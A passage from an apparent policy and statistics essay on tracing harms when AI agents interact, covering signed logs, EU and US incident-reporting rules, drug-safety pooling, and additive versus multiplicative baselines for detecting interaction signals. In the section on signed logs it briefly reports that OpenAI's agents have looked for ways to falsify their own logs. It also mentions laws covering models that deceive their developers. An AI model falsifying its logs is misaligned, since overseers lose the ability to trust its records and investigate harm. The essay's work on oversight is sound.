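Current practice does little to close this gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and finds that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly describe a way to trace their systems' outputs further along the chain. NVIDIA uses a watermark, a hidden pattern in the output that identifies its origin. The watermark could show which company's model produced a message, but thousands of businesses may use that model. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity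 among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

A remedy could combine shared identities with signed logs. When the shopping agent first contacts the seller, it would create a random reference number and attach it to every message. Each operator would log that number, the identity and version of both agents, the time, and a fingerprint of the message (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text), then cryptographically sign the entry. If the present arrived late, an investigator could request both logs by reference number and compare them. Web developers already use a similar standard, Trace Context, to follow requests between services, but it does not establish who runs an agent or whether a log has been falsified.

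A signature proves who made an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry was originally true. This matters because OpenAI's agents have looked for ways to falsify their own logs. Comparing two independent logs offers some protection, because a message should have the same fingerprint at both ends. If the fingerprints differ, at least one record is wrong. This check fails if both operators, or both agents, hide the same thing.

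Retention and privacy are more common problems. An investigator needs both companies to have kept their logs until somebody noticed the harm, yet the logs may contain the customer's address, purchases and bank details. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends replacing names with codes and collecting as little sensitive data as possible, but notes that this can remove details needed to trace an incident. Attackers have also re-identified people in data that companies had disguised. Operators could limit the risk by sending the central database only the systems' identities and versions, the times and the harm, and holding back the messages until an investigator has a reason to ask for them.

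### Who has to report

Voluntary reports alone are unlikely to cover both sides of an exchange. The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest legal duty to report so far. Article 73 requires providers, the companies that place high-risk AI systems on the market, to notify national authorities of serious incidents. The Act defines these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must separately report serious incidents they identify.

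The European Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the deadlines: normally 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, 10 if someone may have died, and two for serious infrastructure disruption or widespread infringements. A company may file an incomplete report first and add to it later. After reporting, it must not alter the system in ways that could affect the investigation without informing the authorities. This rule is valuable for software that changes weekly, but the company behind the other system can still update it unless that company has reported too.

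The firm expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. Article 73 has little practical effect for these systems until the rules that define them apply.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance assumes a single system at fault and a single occurrence. They want the guidance to state that harm can arise when AI systems interact, and they cite the German petrol prices as an example. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which campaigns on such risks.

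The criticism is fairer about the form than about the law. The Act covers incidents that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to, and Latham & Watkins report that the Commission regards an indirect causal link as enough. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI produces a wrong medical analysis that does harm only after a doctor acts on it. An interaction harm could therefore qualify. But the Commission's draft form includes the question "What went wrong with the system?", and a provider whose agent worked exactly as intended may reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

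Better wording would not have covered the petrol stations, because the Act does not list setting petrol prices as a high-risk use, and an extra €2 on a tank of fuel is hard to describe as serious harm to property. A late delivery would be excluded for the same reasons. The legal threshold suits catastrophes, but statistical screening works best with many reports of modest harms, which can reveal a pattern before anything terrible happens.

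American state laws set an even higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses the same definition. Both laws cover incidents involving a developer's own model, and neither requires the business operating the other system in an interaction to report anything.

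According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. That claim is too strong if it includes rules for particular machines. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and manufacturers of medical devices must report serious harms whether or not the device contains AI. The claim is more plausible for general AI laws, and the lack of reporting requirements in those laws leaves shopping agents and customer-service agents almost entirely uncovered.

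The people most likely to notice an interaction harm often have no official way to report it. Fernández Ashman and colleagues note that the draft EU guidance provides no structured route for users, researchers or civil-society groups. This omission is serious because people notice much that automatic monitoring misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of failures in generative-AI cloud services, which found that people had reported 38.3% of them. Only six of the 11 developers in its policy comparison explicitly described a channel for users or others to report problems.

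An agent could also draft the report. For example, when a customer complains, the agent could attach the versions, reference number and sequence of messages, and the customer could describe the harm. However, an agent involved in the harm should not be able to decide whether the report is sent.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a reporting system for AI modelled on medicine's reporting of "adverse events", or harms after treatment. They argued that existing regulators could act on many of the problems it uncovered without new powers over AI. That is promising for harms from interacting systems, because an energy regulator or a consumer-protection agency may already have authority over both companies involved, though it would first need reports that cover both companies' systems.

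### Who could pool the reports

Countries solved this problem for drug safety by separating the collection of reports from the power to act on them. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in several countries, ten countries began pooling their reports in 1968 under the World Health Organization's Programme for International Drug Monitoring. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has run the shared database since 1978. The database now holds tens of millions of reports from more than 150 countries, which national centres collect and send on in a common format. The Uppsala centre looks for signals of possible harm and reports them to members, but national regulators decide whether to withdraw a drug or fine a company.

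Some existing bodies could fill parts of this role for AI. The AI Incident Database builds its records from public documents, so confidential company reports would not fit. The OECD has a common reporting framework and government members, but its monitor still depends on the press. European authorities will have the legal power to demand reports. However, Mengesha and colleagues note that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and those on the most powerful general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, with no mandate to combine the reports or share them publicly.

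The split could easily separate two reports of one interaction. If a hospital's scheduling system, built by a Spanish company, clashed with an assistant running on a large general-purpose model, the Spanish authority might receive one report and the AI Office the other, under different reference numbers. The draft guidance would split reports further, because operators of critical infrastructure would report most incidents under their own sector's rules.

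An online marketplace that requires its participants to report incidents may be the easiest place to start. It already records which agents took part in each transaction and handles complaints from buyers and sellers. It could run a small version of the drug-safety database years before governments agreed on a global one. But its records would cover only its own trades, and it might be slow to publicise harms that reflected badly on it. An independent body would still have to combine the records of several marketplaces.

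The first objection is likely to be confidentiality, because a company's logs may reveal its customers, its suppliers and how its agent negotiates. In American crash reporting, companies may ask the regulator to withhold the software version and the description of the crash from the public. When it does, outside researchers can't tell whether two crashes involved the same version. A pooling body could keep such details private and give researchers a code for each version that stays the same across reports, so that they could count versions without knowing which company each belonged to.

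Companies may also fear that a court will treat a report as a confession. American drug regulations address this by stating that a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. AI reports would need similar wording, and perhaps legal protection for companies that accuse others, since a useful report has to name a competitor's or customer's system on suspicion alone. Without such protection, each operator has a reason to blame the other or to file nothing. Insurance exclusions could make the fear worse. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention three insurers that want to exclude some AI-related liabilities from their policies, which would leave a company to pay for any claim its own report helped to start.

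Competition law makes it harder to collect reports about pricing agents, because rivals that share current prices or sales data may break the law even if they do so for safety reasons. The restriction is reasonable, since giving every petrol station access to the others' pricing logs could have helped them keep prices high. An independent body could instead collect the logs from each company separately, delay their release, and return only combined results. Companies would probably want competition authorities to approve the arrangement before they sent any data, especially if the investigation concerned a suspected cartel.

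## Calculating how many reports to expect without an interaction

Suppose a database holds 500 reports that name the same shopping agent and the same seller's agent, and 40 of them describe the same harm: the customer received and paid for an order twice. Whether 40 is a lot depends on how many such reports to expect without an interaction. Drug-safety analysts estimate this number for a pair of drugs from the reports that name only one of them, or neither.

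The first step is to sort every report in the database into four groups. The table does this for the two agents, using invented numbers. Each cell shows how many of the group's reports describe a duplicate order, followed by their share of the group's reports, which is the relative reporting rate.

| | Seller's agent not named | Seller's agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent not named | 200 of 200,000 (f00 = 0.001) | 40 of 4,000 (f01 = 0.01) |
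| Shopping agent named | 100 of 5,000 (f10 = 0.02) | 40 of 500 (f11 = 0.08) |

In the labels, the first digit is 1 if the reports name the shopping agent, and the second digit is 1 if they name the seller's agent. Each f value is a share of reports, so an f10 of 0.02 does not mean that 2% of the shopping agent's orders went wrong.

Comparing f11 only with the higher of the two single rates, 2%, is not enough to show an interaction. *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* (Norén, Sundberg and colleagues, 2007) criticises earlier screening methods that relied on this comparison. If each agent causes some duplicate orders by itself, either one can cause a duplicate when an order involves both, so f11 can be somewhat above 2% without an interaction. How far above depends on how the separate effects combine.

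### Adding and multiplying

In an example from Norén and colleagues, 1% of patients who take neither of two drugs have a certain reaction, compared with 3% of those who take only the first drug, 5% of those who take only the second and 10% of those who take both. Without the second drug, the first raises the risk from 1% to 3%, a difference of 2 percentage points and a ratio of 3. With the second drug, it raises the risk from 5% to 10%, a difference of 5 points and a ratio of 2. (The paper's own description accidentally swaps these two situations.) The second drug therefore makes the first drug's effect larger when measured as a difference but smaller when measured as a ratio.

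The additive baseline adds each drug's extra risk to the background risk. With a background of 1%, plus 2 points for the first drug and 4 for the second, the expected risk for patients who take both is 7%. The multiplicative baseline instead multiplies the background risk by each drug's risk ratio, which gives 1% × 3 × 5 = 15%. The actual 10% is therefore higher than expected under the additive baseline but lower than expected under the multiplicative one.

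If the background risk is p00 and the two drugs, taken alone, multiply it by a and b, then the multiplicative baseline is p00 × ab and the additive baseline is p00 × (a + b − 1). The difference is p00 × (a − 1)(b − 1), which here is 1% × 2 × 4, or 8 percentage points. The difference is zero if either drug has no effect by itself, which is why the choice of baseline didn't matter for the German petrol stations. If both drugs raise the risk, the multiplicative baseline is higher, so any risk above it is also above the additive baseline.

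VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction* points out that if two exposures both affect an outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. Without a named scale, the claim that two systems "interact" therefore means little more than that both affect the outcome.

### From risks to shares of reports

These examples use risks, meaning the chance of harm per patient. A database of reports contains only shares, so Norén and colleagues derive the shares that the additive baseline for risks implies.

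Let a0 be the chance that a patient who takes neither drug has the reaction, and let a1 and a2 be the extra chances from the first and second drug. If the three causes act independently, a patient on both drugs avoids the reaction only when none of the causes produces it, so the risk is 1 − (1 − a0)(1 − a1)(1 − a2). When the chances are small, the risk is very close to a0 + a1 + a2. For example, with chances of 1%, 2% and 4%, the exact risk is 6.9% and the sum is 7%.

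Now let m be the chance that a patient has some other reaction that could lead to a report. Norén and colleagues assume that m is the same in all four groups and that doctors report every kind of reaction equally often. The share of first-drug reports that describe the reaction is then (a0 + a1) / (a0 + a1 + m). The odds are simpler. They are the reports that describe the reaction divided by those that don't, or f / (1 − f), and every group has the same m underneath:

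odds00 = a0 / m

odds10 = (a0 + a1) / m

odds01 = (a0 + a2) / m

odds11 = (a0 + a1 + a2) / m = odds10 + odds01 − odds00

The last line subtracts odds00 because the background appears in both of the other terms. To turn odds back into a share, one calculates 1 − 1 / (odds + 1). The expected share for the pair, which Norén and colleagues write as g11, is therefore:

g11 = 1 − 1 / (odds10 + odds01 − odds00 + 1)

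The expected count is g11 multiplied by the number of reports that name both drugs. The calculation uses those reports for nothing else, so an interaction can't inflate the baseline that analysts use to detect it.

Adding the shares directly is simpler but overestimates the combined share when the shares are large, because extra reports of a reaction also increase the total number of reports. If a reaction made up 60% of the reports on one drug and 70% of those on another, the sum would be an impossible 130%. The corresponding odds are 1.5 and 2.33. If the background is negligible, they add up to 3.83, which is a share of 79%.

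The formula also needs a correction for drugs whose single rate is below the background. Taken literally, such a rate means that the drug prevents the reaction, and subtracting the background would make the expected count for the pair too low or even negative. Norén and colleagues replace any single-drug odds below odds00 with odds00, which treats the drug as harmless.

One of their test cases, delayed bleeding in women who took the antifungal itraconazole with an oral contraceptive, shows how much the correction matters. Only 16 reports named itraconazole without a contraceptive, and none of them mentioned delayed bleeding, compared with a background rate of 0.5%. Of the 23 reports that named both drugs, 10 mentioned delayed bleeding. That is about 380 times the 0.03 reports analysts would expect without the correction, and about 71 times the 0.14 they would expect with it. The pair stands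 out either way, but the larger ratio comes mostly from relying too heavily on so few reports of itraconazole without a contraceptive.

The assumption that m is constant will often be wrong for AI systems. A popular shopping agent might attract thousands of complaints about forgotten passwords, which would lower the share of complaints that describe duplicate orders without making the agent any safer. Norén and colleagues suggest comparing the reaction only with others that neither drug is likely to affect. For the two agents, an analyst might count only complaints about purchases. Choosing the comparison takes expert judgement for each pair, so in routine screening they use all other reactions.

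### Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil

A method of screening for drug interactions is of little use if it can't detect the one between cerivastatin and gemfibrozil. Cerivastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, could cause a dangerous breakdown of muscle called rhabdomyolysis. Taking it with gemfibrozil, another treatment for blood fats, made this much more likely, and the official advice was against combining them from the day cerivastatin went on sale.

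At the end of 2004, the World Health Organization's database held 1,431 reports that named both cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, and 1,084 of them, or 76%, described muscle breakdown. The share was 25% in reports that named only cerivastatin, 4% in those that named only gemfibrozil and 0.1% in those that named neither. The odds for those three groups are 0.333, 0.043 and 0.001, so the expected odds for the pair without an interaction are 0.333 + 0.043 − 0.001, or about 0.376. That converts to an expected share (g11) of 27%, or about 391 reports, and the database held 2.8 times as many.

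Norén and colleagues express such ratios as omega (Ω), the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected reports. Ω is 0 when the two are equal and rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. They add 0.5 to both counts before dividing, which pulls Ω towards zero when reports are few. Here Ω rounds to 1.47 with or without the addition.

Logistic regression, a standard method, gives the opposite answer because it assumes that separate effects multiply the odds. Gemfibrozil alone has about 45 times the background odds of muscle breakdown and cerivastatin alone about 345 times. With background odds of 0.001, the expected odds for the pair are 45 × 345 × 0.001, or about 15, which means about 1,340 of the joint reports (94%) should have described muscle breakdown. Only 1,084 did, so the regression gave a negative interaction, as if each drug gave some protection against the other. Multiplying the shares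 instead of the odds would produce an expected share of more than 1,000%.

The multiplicative baseline can hide an interaction when the harm is very rare in the rest of the database. Even a modest rate for one drug is then a huge multiple of the background rate, and multiplying two such ratios makes the expected rate for the pair so high that an interaction can hardly show. Incomplete reports make this worse. If a doctor forgets to list gemfibrozil, a case caused by both drugs is counted against cerivastatin alone. The resulting increase in cerivastatin's odds is added once to the additive baseline but 45 times to the multiplicative one. Complaints that name only one of two AI systems have the same effect.

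Norén and colleagues found something similar for the heart drug digoxin and the antibiotic clarithromycin. Of 85 reports naming both, 35 described a raised drug level. The additive baseline predicts about 10 such reports, but the multiplicative baseline predicts about 35, so logistic regression shows no interaction. The choice of baseline hardly mattered for terfenadine and ketoconazole. The share of reports describing ventricular fibrillation, a fatal heart rhythm, was barely above the background when ketoconazole was taken alone, and both baselines predicted about 0.3 reports for the pair, compared with five actual reports.

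The cerivastatin reports were not all independent, because about 600 very similar ones on this pair came from a single law firm. Even if all 600 described muscle breakdown and an analyst excluded them, 484 of the remaining 831 joint reports (58%) would describe it, more than twice the expected 27%.

### Eight pairs under both baselines

*Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database* (Thakrar, Grundschober and Doessegger, 2007) compared the baselines on four drug pairs known to interact and four with no evidence of an interaction. The data came from the US Food and Drug Administration's database, which then held about three million reports. The first four rows of the table are the known interactions. The expected counts are calculated from the paper's figures using simple shares instead of odds, as the paper does.

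| Pair and harm | Observed | Expected by adding | Expected by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin and ciclosporin, muscle disease | 25 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| Methotrexate and diclofenac, bone marrow depression | 27 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| Ketoconazole and terfenadine, abnormal heart rhythm | 7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Cisapride and erythromycin, abnormal heart rhythm | 16 | 6.3 | 50.7 |
| Methotrexate and rofecoxib, bone marrow depression | 2 | 12.2 | 6.0 |
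| Fluvastatin and ciclosporin, muscle disease | 1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Cisapride and azithromycin, abnormal heart rhythm | 2 | 5.7 | 18.0 |
| Fexofenadine and ketoconazole, abnormal heart rhythm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All four known interactions were significantly above the additive baseline, but only methotrexate with diclofenac was clearly above the multiplicative one. Simvastatin with ciclosporin was borderline, ketoconazole with terfenadine could have been chance, and cisapride with erythromycin was significantly below it. None of the other four pairs exceeded either baseline.

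For cisapride and erythromycin, the abnormal rhythm accounted for 22 in every 1,000 events reported with both drugs. Thakrar and colleagues calculated that a multiplicative interaction would have required about 84 per 1,000. They rounded the background rate to 0.2 per 1,000, and the unrounded counts give about 70. Either way, the combination would have had to produce at least three times as many reports of the rhythm for this method to detect an interaction.

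Eight pairs are a small test, and the four without an interaction were easy to classify. In three of them, the harm made up a smaller share of reports for the pair than for one of the drugs alone, so almost any method would have correctly found no interaction. The fourth, fluvastatin with ciclosporin, is based on a single case.

*Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019) reports a later comparison covering many more pairs. The additive model detected 95.6% of the interactions in a reference set, and the multiplicative model detected 65.5%. The additive model correctly cleared 96.9% of the other pairs, against 98.8% for the multiplicative model. However, the reference set came from another screening formula, based mainly on whether the pair's rate was more than twice the higher of the two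 single-drug rates. The comparison therefore measures how well the formulas agree and gives little evidence of how well they find real interactions.

### The two agents again

The same calculation applies to the shopping agent and the seller's agent. Their single rates of 0.02 and 0.01 and the background rate of 0.001 give odds of 0.0204, 0.0101 and 0.0010. The expected odds for the pair are 0.0295 and g11 is 0.0287, so about 14.3 of the 500 joint reports should describe duplicate orders. The actual number is 40, which is 2.8 times as many. Ω is the base-2 logarithm of 40.5 / 14.8, or 1.45. Without the 0.5 added to each count, it would be 1.48.

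The shopping agent has 20 times the background rate and the seller's agent has 10 times, so under the multiplicative baseline the pair should have 200 times the background rate, or 100 reports (20% of the joint reports). Logistic regression, which multiplies odds, gives about 85. An analyst using this baseline would conclude that the two agents cause surprisingly few duplicate orders together, whereas the additive baseline would lead an analyst to investigate the pair.

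The multiplicative result also depends heavily on what else is in the database. If the public sent in another 200,000 complaints about fake images, none naming either agent or mentioning a duplicate order, the background rate would fall by half, to 0.0005. The multiplicative baseline would double from 100 reports to 200, while the additive baseline would rise only from 14.3 to 14.6. The background for drugs at least consists of reactions to other medicines, but a general AI incident database might mix duplicate orders with car crashes and deepfakes. The multiplicative baseline's sensitivity to such reports is therefore a good practical reason to prefer adding, and to leave unrelated complaints out of the comparison.

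### Which baseline to use

The additive baseline is lower than the multiplicative one whenever both products raise the risk, so it will detect more interactions. Tests like those of Thakrar and colleagues can't show whether it is the right baseline, because that depends on what people want to know.

Kenneth Rothman, Sander Greenland and Alexander Walker argued in 1980 that the number of people harmed is what matters for public health and personal decisions. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 customers use one system and 1,000 use another, and that the risks are those in Norén's example: 1% with neither system, 3% and 5% with one, and 10% with both. If no customer uses both systems, 30 + 50 = 80 customers suffer harm. If the same 1,000 customers use both, 100 of them suffer harm, as do 10 of the customers who use neither, for a total of 110, or 30 more. If the joint risk were 7%, the additive baseline,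 the total would be 80 in both cases. If it were 15%, the multiplicative baseline, 160 customers would suffer harm when the same customers use both systems, twice as many as when none do, but an analyst who multiplies would report no interaction.

VanderWeele and Knol cite a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. Removing asbestos would prevent about 36 cancers per 1,000 smokers and fewer than 6 per 1,000 non-smokers. The risk ratios alone might suggest protecting non-smokers first, because asbestos multiplied their risk by 6.1 and smokers' risk by only 4.7.

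Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, add to the 1980 argument the condition that the cost of a decision must correspond to the number of cases. That seems reasonable for duplicate orders. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote a 2007 reporting guideline that describes a "consensus" in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) find that recent work favours it too. However, VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which only one reported an additive measure. They suspect that most researchers use a multiplicative scale because standard software does so automatically.

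There is also a serious case for multiplying, because some harms need two independent steps and a different product may affect each one. In an example from VanderWeele and Knol, a disease develops only if two stages both occur, each with a 1% chance, so the background risk is 0.01%. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk is 0.02% with the first exposure, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both. The exposures multiply the background risk by 2 and 5 separately and by 10 together, and neither changes what the other does. An analyst who added the two increases to the background risk would expect 0.06% and so would report an interaction.

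Many AI safeguards work this way. A wrong order might go through only if a shopping agent picks the wrong item and the seller's agent then fails to query it. If the first agent makes more mistakes than usual and the second catches fewer, reports for the pair will exceed the additive baseline even though the agents have no special problem interacting. Customers really are worse off when these two agents are paired, so the excess is not a false alarm. But an investigator who assumed the agents were misreading each other's messages, as with the "deadline" field, could waste a lot of time.

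VanderWeele and Knol also mention, in favor of ratios, that they seem to vary less between studies. In one survey of 125 pooled analyses, results differed noticeably between studies in 47% of the analyses when researchers used risk differences and in 35% when they used odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol caution that part of this difference may only reflect how easily variation can be detected with each measure. If ratios are steadier, a departure from the multiplicative baseline is more surprising and so more informative.

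VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative measures. For screening, it makes sense to use the additive baseline first, because the purpose is to find pairs that harm more people than expected, and then to treat an excess over the multiplicative baseline as a sign of a stronger interaction, as Thakrar and colleagues suggest. Norén and colleagues advise against showing reviewers Ω by itself. Reviewers can judge and question a result if they see that 8% of joint reports describe duplicate orders, against an expected 2.9% and single-system rates of 2% and 1%.

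### When some cases must need both causes

An excess over the additive baseline does not prove that any particular harm needed both systems. *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2006) derives stricter tests. If the true risks satisfy p11 − p10 − p01 > 0, some cases would occur with both causes present but not with either one alone.

The proof takes two steps. For each order, let D11 be 1 if the order would go wrong with both systems present and 0 otherwise. Define D10 and D01 the same way for the first system alone and the second system alone.

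1. If no order needs both systems, every order that would go wrong with both would also go wrong with at least one of them alone, so D11 ≤ D10 + D01 for every order.
2. Averaging over all orders gives p11 ≤ p10 + p01, so if p11 is larger than that sum, some orders must need both systems.

*General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) uses the same argument to prove a version for any number of causes.

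In the earlier example, 10 orders in 10,000 go wrong when neither system takes part, 20 when only the first does and 30 when only the second does. The additive baseline is 40 (20 + 30 − 10), but the two single-system rates add up to 50. A joint rate of 42 is above the baseline but doesn't prove that any order needed both systems to go wrong. A joint rate of 60 does prove it, and VanderWeele and Knol explain that the excess over 50 is a lower bound, so at least 10 orders in 10,000 need both. But 60 is also the multiplicative baseline for this pair (20 × 30 ÷ 10), so an analyst who used that baseline would find no interaction even though some failures certainly require both systems.

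These orders are not necessarily interaction harms in the strict sense, because some might also have gone wrong with neither system present. Showing that some orders go wrong only when both systems are present requires p11 to exceed p10 + p01 + p00, which is 60 here. A rate of 60 just misses this threshold, while a rate of 200 easily exceeds it.

If neither system can ever prevent the harm, an excess over the additive baseline is enough to indicate an interaction. That assumption is plausible for smoking and lung cancer but poor for AI agents, which sometimes catch errors that a person would have made.

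The test can miss an interaction, though a positive result is still informative. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill if exposed to either of two causes and one who falls ill only if exposed to both. Each cause alone makes one of them ill, a risk of 50%, and both causes together make both people ill, a risk of 100%. The two separate risks add up to the combined risk, so the test finds no interaction, even though the second person falls ill only because the causes act together.

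Researchers often have only risk ratios, but these are enough, because dividing every risk by p00 doesn't change the direction of the inequality. In *Assessing Mechanistic Interaction Between Coinfecting Pathogens for Diarrheal Disease*, VanderWeele (2012) applied the test to two gut infections. Rotavirus alone multiplied the risk of diarrhoea by 2.63, the parasite *Giardia* alone by 1.13, and both together by 10.72. Since 10.72 is far above 2.63 + 1.13, some people must have had diarrhoea only because they had both infections, provided that nothing else explained the pattern. The study adjusted for age, but VanderWeele notes that diet, income or the number of children in a household might also have mattered. He judged that such factors would need a very strong influence to overturn the result.

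The proof also assumes that what happens to one person does not depend on what other people are exposed to. VanderWeele and Richardson give vaccination as an exception, because one person's vaccine can protect others. The test does not apply to the household-energy market either, because whether a customer loses money there depends on how many other customers use shopping agents.

The proof also assumes that each order will definitely succeed or definitely fail under each arrangement, but an agent built on a language model may handle the same order correctly one day and wrongly the next. Even then, if p11 exceeds p10 + p01, the chance of failure with both systems is greater, for at least some orders, than the sum of the chances with each system alone.

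Even a clear pass does not identify a mechanism. The two-stage disease passes, because 0.10% is more than 0.02% + 0.05%, although neither exposure changes what the other does. A pass does mean that some cases need both causes, so changing either one would prevent them. Pearce and Greenland describe 1,000 people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, 35 of whom develop lung cancer. Of these cases, 21 needed both causes, 9 needed only smoking, 4 needed only asbestos and one would have happened anyway. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25, which adds up to more than 35 because the 21 cases that needed both are counted twice. Similarly, if two companies' agents jointly cause a harm, each company could truthfully say that the other could have prevented it.

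None of this works with reporting rates alone, because the test requires harms per order. In the duplicate-orders example, f11 is 0.08 and f10 + f01 is 0.03. These values would pass the test easily if they were harms per order, but they are shares of reports. The next table shows how the same shares could arise without any interaction. All its numbers are invented, and each row covers 100,000 orders.

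| Agents involved | Duplicate orders reported | Other complaints | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Shopping agent only | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Seller's agent only | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Both | 290 | 3,335 | 8% |

If customers report every duplicate order, the pair's true rate is 290 in 100,000. This equals the additive baseline (200 + 100 − 10) and is below the 300 needed to pass the test. The share rises to 8% only because customers whose orders involve both agents have fewer other complaints, perhaps because the two agents sort out refunds quickly between them. Uneven reporting could mislead an analyst in the same way, for instance if customers were more likely to report a duplicate order when both agents were involved.

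To tell a real interaction from this kind of illusion, an analyst needs to know the exposure, which here means how many orders involved neither agent, one of them, or both. Drug regulators' reports can't provide these numbers, but a marketplace's transaction records could, because they include the orders that went well.

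## Finding signals when reports are few and combinations many

The two agents in the duplicate-order example share 40 reports of the same harm, but most pairs of AI systems will have one or two reports of a given harm, if any. With so few reports, the ratio of observed to expected reports can be badly misleading. Suppose one customer complains that a booking agent and a calendar assistant together reserved a flight under a child's nickname, and the expected count under the additive baseline is 0.01. The ratio is 100. For the drugs cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, with 1,084 reports of muscle breakdown, it is 2.8. Ranking combinations by this ratio would put the single complaint far above one of the best-documented drug interactions.

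Odd complaints are also common. If a million combinations each have an expected count of 0.01 reports and none involves an interaction, about 10,000 of them will have at least one report by chance. Each of those will have a ratio of observed to expected reports of 100 or more.

The same thing happens with real drug reports. *Verification of the “Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores”* (Noguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues, 2021) examined 3,924 pairs of drugs that appeared in Japanese reports of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. A simple rule, based mainly on whether the pair's odds ratio was higher than either drug's own, flagged 2,112 pairs, while Ω flagged 712. Many pairs with fewer than ten reports had odds ratios above 50, and the highest was over 700. Nobody has a complete list of the true interactions, so the comparison can't show which of the extra 1,400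 signals were false.

### How Ω treats small numbers

For n observed reports and E expected ones, the formula is:

Ω = log2((n + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

The 0.5 is a pseudo-count added to both the observed and expected numbers of reports. For the misnamed flight, it lowers the ratio from 100 to 1.5 / 0.51, or 2.9, and Ω is 1.56.

The formula also has a Bayesian justification. Let μ be the true ratio of reports to expected reports, so that n follows a Poisson distribution with mean μE. Before looking at the reports, the analyst assumes that μ follows a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5. This distribution has a mean of 1, which corresponds to no interaction, and leaves a chance of about 2.5% that μ is above 5. Its density is proportional to μ^(−0.5) × e^(−0.5μ), and the probability of seeing n reports is proportional to μ^n × e^(−Eμ). Multiplying the two gives:

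μ^(n − 0.5) × e^(−(E + 0.5)μ)

This is another gamma distribution, with parameters n + 0.5 and E + 0.5 and mean (n + 0.5) / (E + 0.5). Ω is the base-2 logarithm of that mean.

Norén and colleagues chose 0.5 because, in the World Health Organization's database, it was just large enough to exclude combinations with fewer than three reports. They note that a very different database might need another value. A collection of AI incidents would be very different, so 0.5 might not suit it.

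Even after shrinkage, Ω is only an estimate, so analysts flag a combination only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above zero. An approximate lower limit takes four steps:

1. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation of n is about √n.
2. The natural logarithm of n then has a standard deviation of about √n / n, or 1/√n.
3. Converting to base 2 means dividing by 0.693, which gives about 1.44/√n.
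4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so the lower limit is about Ω − 2.83/√n.

For the duplicate orders, the lower limit is 1.45 − 2.83/√40, or about 1.0. Even at this cautious estimate, the pair has about twice as many reports as expected. For the flight, the lower limit is 1.56 − 2.83, or −1.27, so there is no signal.

The approximation is too lenient when n is small. Norén and colleagues took their limits directly from the gamma distribution, a stricter method. The table shows what it requires.

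| Reports observed | Highest expected count that still gives a signal | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | No ratio is high enough |
| 3 | 0.34 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 12.1 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 28.5 | 1.4 |

Both methods treat the expected count as known exactly, although it depends on reports that name only one of the two systems. Allowing for this uncertainty would lower the limit for the duplicate orders only slightly, to about 0.94. The uncertainty matters much more for a newly released agent, because few reports will name it alone.

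### Comparing the criteria

*A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* (Jung and Jung, 2024) tested several alternatives to Ω on artificial data in which the true risks were known. Each simulated database had 10 million reports naming neither drug, 100,000 naming each drug alone and 10,000 naming both. Jung and Jung repeated each setting 3,000 times and measured sensitivity, the share of real interactions that a criterion detected, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless pairs that it flagged.

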